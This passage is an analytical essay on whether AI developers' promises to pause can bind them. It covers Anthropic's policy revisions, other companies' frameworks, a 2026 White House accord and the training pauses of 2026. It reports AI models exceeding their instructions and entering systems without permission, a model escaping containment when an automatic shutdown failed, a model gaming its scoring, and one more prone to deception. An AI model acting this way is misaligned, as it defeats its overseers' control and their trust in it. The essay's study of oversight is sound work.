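A conditional commitment is weak if the condition is vague, because outsiders then can't show that the developer broke it. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give European countries more aid for sound policies and less for unsound ones. It had never fixed the amounts they would otherwise get, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or cut a country's aid. Schelling thought this made the announcement implausible. He advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room for judgment as possible,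 even if the line had to be somewhat arbitrary.

Even with an exact threshold, a promise to stop is weaker if the developer runs the tests itself. The developer chooses which test to use and how hard to try to bring out dangerous behavior. It can also put off the test most likely to show that the threshold has been crossed, which leaves no breach to discover and no need to falsify results.

A developer that is free to amend its promise has another way to avoid stopping. It can openly rewrite the promise shortly before the condition is met and accept whatever criticism follows. The strength of the promise then depends on whichever would hurt the developer less, breaking it or changing it.

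What rivals do affects how much a developer loses by keeping its promise to stop. In the example, a developer that must decide before it knows what its rivals will do has to be more than about 82 percent sure that they will stop before it would stop too. If all developers reason this way, each may be willing to pause but carry on because it doubts the others.

| Change to the invented example | Cost of pausing | Cost of the cheapest way out | Does the developer pause? |
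| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 | 120 | No |
| Rivals stop | 80 | 120 | Yes |
| Rivals stop, but a vague condition cuts the chance of exposure to 20 percent | 80 | 40 | No |
| Rivals stop, but the developer runs the only tests, which cuts the chance to 30 percent | 80 | 60 | No |
| Rivals stop, but the developer can amend the promise at a cost of 50 | 80 | 50 | No |
| Rivals carry on, but the developer has posted a bond of 350 | 300 | 330 | Yes |

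Agreement among rivals is thus not enough if the promise is weak in other respects.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria, and they feared that these experiments might spread cancer. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

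The moratorium began in July 1974 and lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, the following February, where scientists agreed to resume under strict safety rules. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that everyone observed it. Both had helped organize the conference, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account.

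Many scientists could have broken the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, because the basic technique had become simple. They also had a reason to, since scientists get credit for being first. But they gave up little by pausing. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted seven months, and competitors stopped at the same time. No one lost sales, because the technique had "as yet" no practical application, according to *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the statement that followed the conference.

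American biologists who broke the moratorium, on the other hand, could have lost their funding, although nobody had announced a penalty. They knew that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government agency, funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support. The letter that called for the moratorium had also asked the agency's director to set up a committee to oversee research on the hazards.

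Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the call for the moratorium, had already tried stopping alone. In 1971, his Stanford laboratory gave up a plan to make bacteria carrying genes from a tumor virus after a colleague warned that they might infect people. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that in 1973 Berg's student John Morrow worked with two scientists outside the laboratory, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Berg learned of it only afterward and was upset because his group had lost its claim to be first. Morrow had picked a frog gene partly because it seemed safer, so this wasn't the experiment Berg had shelved. Still, Berg's group lost its lead after pausing alone, whereas the 1974 moratorium held back all the competitors.

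Scientists' behavior changed as the money at stake grew. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The application broke no promise. In 1976 Boyer cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech, and laboratories were soon racing to copy the gene for insulin. Early in 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, used a ring of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified for such work. According to Yi, they kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

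The laboratory in 1977 broke the later NIH rules, not the moratorium, and one case can't establish a trend. But it does fit the condition *C* < *qL*, because an insulin gene was worth far more than a few months' lead on a paper. Privately funded work also fell outside the NIH rules. Today's AI developers are more like the companies in the insulin race than the university laboratories of 1974, since they sell what they make and no single public agency pays for their research.

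### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and was supposed to be free of commercial pressure. It owed its duty to the organization's mission, not to investors, and could remove the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

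OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so, but if the staff had gone to Microsoft, the directors would have had little left to run. This resembles Schelling's point about the bet on the house. When someone else holds a decision, anyone who dislikes it will pressure that person, and OpenAI's directors proved easy to pressure.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 is not a direct test of a pause. The board did not say it had acted to stop dangerous work, and a law firm's later review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not safety concerns. Employees might also accept a delayed training run more readily than the loss of a popular leader, especially if the board explained its reasons, which it largely failed to do in 2023. But a board that ordered a long pause would face the same investors and employees, who would have the same power to leave.

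### Whether reputation is enough

Reputation can be enough to hold a developer to its promise, without a bond or outside judge, if people find out about breaches and the loss of trust lasts. A developer that means to stay in business needs customers, recruits and governments to believe it. Schelling called reputation a "potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only means". If a good reputation is worth 50 a year in the invented example, and a breach has a 60 percent chance of being discovered, the developer would keep its promise only if it expected the damage to last more than ten years.

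People, or at least investors, can quickly forgive a company for abandoning a promise. Nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it still found plenty of buyers for its shares. Those investors may not have been the people who had relied on the pledge, and Anthropic had changed its policy openly, which is better than breaking it in secret. Even so, amending the promise does not seem to have done the company ruinous harm.

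An organization also has to expect future dealings for its reputation to matter. Williamson discusses the economist Lester Telser's idea of a self-enforcing agreement, in which the only remedy for a breach is to stop dealing with whoever committed it. In Telser's model, the agreement fails if both sides know which deal will be the last. Cheating on that deal can't lose either side any future deals, so each expects the other to cheat. That removes the reason for honesty in the deal before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. A developer that believed its next model would settle the race with its rivals might treat that model as the last deal, and that is probably when outsiders would most want it to pause.

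Schelling suggested building trust by dividing a large bargain into small ones. A developer could pause minor projects when it said it would, and let outsiders confirm it. That would be useful practice, but it would show only that the developer keeps its promises when doing so requires little sacrifice.

### When knowledge changes fast

A promise to stop can also be too hard to change. A threshold that seemed sensible at first may measure the wrong thing two years later, and a developer that couldn't revise it might have to stop a harmless model while a dangerous one passed. The history of recombinant DNA research supports this objection. Scientists found within a few years that the dangers were minimal, and Berg and Singer report that most of the experiments were unregulated by 1995. If biologists had bound themselves permanently in 1974, they would have given up new medicines for very little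 safety. Berg and Singer conclude that guidelines should change promptly as evidence comes in.

However, the NIH relaxed the rules; the laboratories did not exempt themselves. The NIH was not entirely impartial, and at a public hearing in 1976 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that scientists who did this research might seem to have a vested interest in the guidelines they recommended. But a laboratory that was losing the insulin race couldn't rewrite the rules by itself when they became inconvenient.

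Businesses have long written contracts that include procedures for changing the terms. Williamson quotes a 32-year agreement to supply coal to the Nevada Power Company, in which both sides accepted that events would make some of the terms unfair. Either side could claim hardship if the contract price differed from the market price by more than 10 percent. They then had 60 days to agree on a remedy before the matter went to arbitration.

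Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that anyone could see a departure from them. To slow changes down, they suggested that new rules for taxes, spending and money might take effect only after two years, with exceptions for emergencies. Two years would be far too long in AI, but a developer could agree that any loosening of its promise would apply only to models it had not yet started to train. It could still learn from experience, but it couldn't use those lessons to exempt a model already in training. If the old threshold turned out to be a bad one, a harmless model might sit unfinished for months, and the developer would have to accept that possibility when it made the promise.

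## The pause commitments AI developers have written, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. A few sentences in each framework determine whether its developer is bound to stop. Anthropic's wording is the easiest to track over time because the company keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has revised eight times.

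### Anthropic's promise before 2026

In the first version, Anthropic grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger protection against misuse and theft at each higher level. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but, in its later words, left ASL-4 and beyond "largely undefined", so the promise to pause was vaguest for the most dangerous models.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still sounded firm, describing the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

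Anthropic's commitment had always included an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI might help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

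The October 2024 version also replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. An argument can include new evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when an argument has failed than when a model has failed a test.

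At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. The company also reported two small lapses of its own. Its latest assessment had come three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

In May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. That may be true, but a company that wanted to escape a requirement would also change it just before it applied.

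On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". A model with this ability would have crossed a threshold that obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later Anthropic abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one. It did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which gave outsiders some of the analysis.

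### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and set itself public safety goals. Stronger protections, including security against theft by hostile governments, became recommendations for the industry, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

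| Version | Promise about stopping | What frees Anthropic to carry on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause if its models' abilities outrun its safeguards | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | A rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | A lack of evidence that either condition holds |
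| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | The same |

Version 3.1, in April, added the language about considering a pause, though a company can choose to pause without a policy. Anthropic described the addition as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had stopped it from pausing whenever it wanted to.

Anthropic's duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as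 good as theirs. It also promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so would cost it no more, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do this.

Neither duty to delay applies in a close race where one competitor is careless. Amodei describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", so Anthropic would probably rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was close. And if even one competitor with a highly capable model has weak safeguards, Anthropic doesn't have to wait until its own safeguards match those of the careful competitors.

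The new version also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if its rivals were careless. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and requires more only if rivals are careful or far behind. Without information about its rivals, Anthropic would have had to keep the strong safeguards under the old policy, but it needs only the weaker ones under the new policy. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies.

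However, Anthropic is more likely to keep the narrower promise. A developer loses less by pausing when it is well ahead or when its rivals are taking the same precautions, and these are the cases the appendix covers.

### How capable is highly capable?

Both duties to delay apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic's models count as highly capable if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

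Anthropic defines a dramatic speedup as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, bigger computers and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year. Doubling the rate of progress would multiply that scale by 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

In July 2026 the company said it would not count a case in which AI tools only kept progress from slowing down, because progress might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

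Anthropic's definition of this threshold refers to AI capabilities as a whole, and compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in a year sounds close to the threshold, but it covers only well-specified tasks. People inside the company could disagree for months about whether they had reached the threshold, and the old thresholds had the same problem.

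### Who decides, and who can change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve. This check is useful because that argument is the easiest one for a company in a race to believe.

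Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the company can change its promise without advance notice. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

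Some revisions have strengthened oversight. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. Otherwise, Anthropic has to get a review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can publish their criticism but can't stop the work.

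Anthropic's October 19 roadmap set a goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic said it made the change mainly because of what would happen if one developer paused alone, though it acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen". Suppose four companies are about to train dangerous models, and one of them stops to build better safeguards. The other three carry on, and the one with the weakest protections sets the pace. The dangerous models still get built, while the careful company falls behind and can no longer study the most advanced models or show others how to make them safer.

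Anthropic had hoped that governments and other developers would have joined it by this point, and planned to urge them to act by showing them the evidence when one of its models crossed a threshold. But the evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic found that the US government had come to prioritize competitiveness and economic growth over safety.

Some of the required safeguards may also be beyond any single company. The research organization RAND has described a security standard, SL5, meant to stop the most capable government hackers. RAND called it "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A company that had promised to reach SL5 before training its next model might therefore never be able to train one.

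A strict pledge can even discourage honesty, because a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means an expensive pause. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would tempt it to play down its models' danger. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why, which they think was best. Anthropic had considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would have defeated the policy's purpose.

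### The critics' case

A pledge that a company would probably break can still do some good. Williams and Freund were skeptical that Anthropic would ever have paused, but they point out that the pledge made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk and explaining why the company is going ahead would cause as much alarm as a pause. Dropping the pledge lowers *L* in the condition *C* < *qL*, because a company loses less by carrying on if it never promised to stop.

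Some critics also feel misled. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, published an essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*, which recommended such policies as a way to get a pause with clear conditions for ending it. The essay didn't bind Anthropic, but given Hubinger's role, outsiders could reasonably read the policy as a kind of pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it.

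Ambiguous evidence is a fairly weak reason for dropping the pledge. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, it put the stronger safeguards in place anyway and found the burden reasonable. So the old policy could work without clear evidence, at least while the burden of the safeguards stayed reasonable. The ambiguity was a bigger problem when Anthropic tried to persuade others.

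The argument about rivals is better, but it shows only that stopping alone for a long time could be harmful. A short stop is different, and Anthropic itself chose to delay training in November without waiting for anyone else. The argument also gives no reason to avoid smaller promises. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending or staff for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

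They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. The company has since done more. In November Amodei outlined a law that would include outside testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI systems could improve themselves, and measures to pace the most advanced AI development.

Anthropic had good reason to replace a pledge it didn't expect to keep. The replacement is harder to justify, because it doesn't cover the most likely kind of race and releases the company from its commitment whenever it lacks information. Anthropic could instead have promised to delay a highly capable model unless it had evidence that a careless rival was close. That promise would still have addressed the problem of stopping alone.

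### What other developers have promised

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By the end of 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty for the eight that hadn't published.

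The frameworks turned that shared promise into very different clauses. The table covers versions that four developers published in 2025.

| Developer and date | Condition | Action | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the "Critical" level of capability | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for that level | The chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints; a board committee can reverse the decision |
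| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Tests suggest that available safeguards may not be enough for a model | Possibly put release or further development on hold | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough | Stop development | Senior managers |
| xAI, August 2025 | Leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely | Shut the system down temporarily | The company |

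OpenAI and Meta used the firmest language, but both kept some control over whether they would have to stop. OpenAI's halt ends once OpenAI itself has written the required specification, although it must also have safeguards in place while it develops a model at the Critical level. Meta's condition applies only if its model "uniquely" enables the catastrophe, so Meta could argue that the condition isn't met if a rival's model could do the same damage.

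Google DeepMind said only that its response might include a hold, so it could continue without breaking its commitment. xAI's clause covers systems already running. It could lead xAI to withdraw a system, but it doesn't specify when the company must stop training.

All four companies can change these policies without an outsider's consent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, made their promises depend on competitors, though Anthropic gave up a more explicit pledge to do so. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind warned that its use of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

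Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded all twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) based 65 criteria on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they organize responsibility for them. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent.

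Almost none of the companies had specified the capability level at which they would pause development. The researchers counted this among the most serious gaps, along with the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company with a poor framework might still stop in time. But without a stated stopping point, outsiders have nothing to hold the company to. The study also came out before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

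Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic addresses these requirements in separate documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

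*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

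None of these layers includes a duty to stop. A board committee might decide that pausing training was the only way to fix a problem, and an auditor's report would give it a reason to do so. But a company could keep training while it worked on the problem and still claim to be following the accord.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so breaking it carries no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that ignored the accord might annoy the president, which could harm the company, though nobody can say in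 advance how much.

The original accord had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that by January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have the board committee meet.

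These dates make part of the accord easy to check. In January anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't can't claim the requirement was ambiguous. But Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could meet the first deadline long before anyone outside it knew whether its controls worked.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law. If Congress enacted the accord unchanged, companies would be legally required to watch for danger and fix it, but they would still have no rule about when to stop.

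## The training pauses of 2026 and what they show

Two of the companies that signed the White House accord, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already stopped some of their training by then, though no law or regulator required it. They paused, restricted or delayed work on unreleased models several times between July and November 2026. Most of these actions followed incidents in which AI models went beyond their instructions and, in some cases, got into computer systems they had no permission to use.

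### OpenAI slows down in August

Immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each job before letting it restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company was also pausing any work on its upcoming model Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Astra had done very well in tests of hacking ability. Only the night before, OpenAI had concluded from these results that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework. A model at that level could, for example, plan and carry out a new kind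 of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs gave it more evidence that the model would behave. The company gave no dates for the two-week halt, which seems to have ended by the time of the announcement. Condon dates OpenAI's first halt to July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the two-week halt the first time the company had paused any development over safety. That overlooks at least one pause in internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* quotes OpenAI saying in July that it had cut off access to a model, strengthened the safeguards and restored access.

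The restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a developer acting on an earlier written promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at the Critical level even for a model the company never plans to release. OpenAI acted while still unsure whether Astra had reached that level, which was more cautious than the promise literally required. But some training and testing continued in environments that met the new security rules. OpenAI wrote those rules and judged which work met them, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped everything it had promised to stop.

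### Eleven days in September

On September 20 an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. The company suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume after confirming that its fixes worked and attacking its own defenses again to test them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company also abandoned the training run that had produced the model and planned a new one.

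OpenAI resumed work on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public learned of this on October 23, when OpenAI said it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use, with tighter security and no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

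The September incident also tested a much smaller promise to stop. In August OpenAI had introduced a rule for its most serious alerts: if staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. When the model escaped, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Technical problems delayed the stop even though nobody at OpenAI had to worry about investors or rivals to end one run. A company that plans to halt all its training in an emergency has many more things that could go wrong.

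On September 28, three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The cancellation meant giving up a product that was nearly ready to sell, but it was not a pause in training, nor was it a withdrawal, since nobody outside the company had started using the model.

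### Anthropic's quieter pause and its announced delay

In mid-August Anthropic looked like the company that had carried on. It concluded in its latest risk report that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented Anthropic and OpenAI as publicly diverging on safety. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 but had not released it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

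On August 31 Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had paused some training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that after incidents in July involving Anthropic's own models, the company stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them.) It had also paused some tests of hacking ability. Most of the training had restarted by the time of the announcement, though some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review. The pause had probably already begun when Anthropic published its risk report. The two statements are compatible because the pause covered only part of the training, but someone who read only the risk report would have been misled.

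Anthropic had made less visible pauses before the July incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on a model that had begun to game its scoring, and restarted from an earlier copy. By April it was building training environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to them for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated those only after fixing them. Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work.

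On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining from November to January. The delay did not cover the rest of the company's research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). ABC News reported that Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is experimental and applies only to research that expands AI capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), so staff can apparently use a new model for other work right away.

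### The stops side by side

| Stop | What set it off | Promised in advance? | Who could verify it | What continued | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August 7 | Test results | Yes, at least in part | OpenAI's staff | Astra work that met the new security rules | Slower development of Astra |
| OpenAI halts reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run, disclosed August 18 | The July attack and Astra's test results | No specific promise | OpenAI's staff | Smaller runs and evaluations | Research delays and more monitoring |
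| OpenAI suspends its most advanced work for 11 days, from September 20 | A model's escape | No specific promise | OpenAI's staff | Work on less capable models | 11 days and an abandoned run |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Poor results in alignment tests | No specific promise | Anyone could see that it was not on sale, but OpenAI had the test results | Sales of existing models | A planned October release |
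| Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning, disclosed August 31 | The July incidents | No specific promise | Anthropic's staff | Lower-risk training and sales | Several weeks of some training |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 30 | A wish for a "higher standard of safety" | No, it had dropped its pledge | Anthropic's staff, and perhaps its embedded evaluators | Other research and sales | At least six weeks, and more than 100 staff moved |

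Neither company put a dollar figure on any of this. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

The column on verification shows the biggest gap. METR (2026) studied the Hugging Face attack without payment from OpenAI, but did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. Anthropic also planned a METR review of its July incidents. An outside expert could therefore confirm that something had gone wrong, but not that a company had stopped training or for how long.

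### How the theories fare

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped work more than once while growing fast and competing closely, which disproves the prediction that AI developers would be unable to stop. The stops are also evidence against a simple version of escalation of commitment, in which people try to rescue what they have already invested in. OpenAI abandoned a training run and a nearly finished product, and Anthropic threw away three days of work. These were small losses for such large companies, though, and each could start again within days or weeks.

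Denial appeared at lower levels of Anthropic. Automated monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company suspects such flaws contributed to the July incidents. The reviewers' mistake resembles that of the school superintendents who refused to believe their enrollment figures, though the reviewers may have had too many warnings to check. When a company is in a hurry, its reviewers may also be most inclined to dismiss the warnings that would cause the longest delays.

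The companies' response to danger partly fits threat rigidity. Both returned to reinforcement learning, a familiar method that they blamed for some of the trouble, with stronger barriers and more monitoring. But unlike the newspapers that paid for websites and then ran them like newspapers, Anthropic also changed a routine. After its April freeze, every repaired environment had to pass a rebuilt review before staff could use it in another run.

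The evidence is weakest on whether companies would keep expensive promises. A two-week pause that leaves the rest of the business running costs so little that even a company only modestly concerned about its reputation would accept it. OpenAI's halts in August and September lasted 25 days in total, and neither covered all its work. A company willing to stop for a year if necessary could have behaved this way, but so could one that would never stop for more than a month.

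The prediction that plans would be thin fits these events better. Apart from the restrictions on Astra, the companies decided what to stop and when to restart as they went along. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach broader than its framework. In comments to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

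Astra is also the only case that bears on whether a developer will reinterpret a plan when following it starts to hurt the company. OpenAI read the condition broadly, which counts against the prediction that developers will do this. It could have decided that "cannot rule out" was not the same as "reaches" and carried on without openly breaking its word. But it then applied the required action selectively, which is consistent with the prediction.

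Three of the six stops in the table directly followed an incident. Tests prompted two more, and only Anthropic's November delay had no particular trigger. That is better than always waiting for an accident, but all six came during or after a summer of accidents, and companies that learn to stop by having incidents are relying on the early ones being mild. Roon, an online commentator widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the August pauses and added, "Next time let's do it proactively".

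### Why the companies stopped

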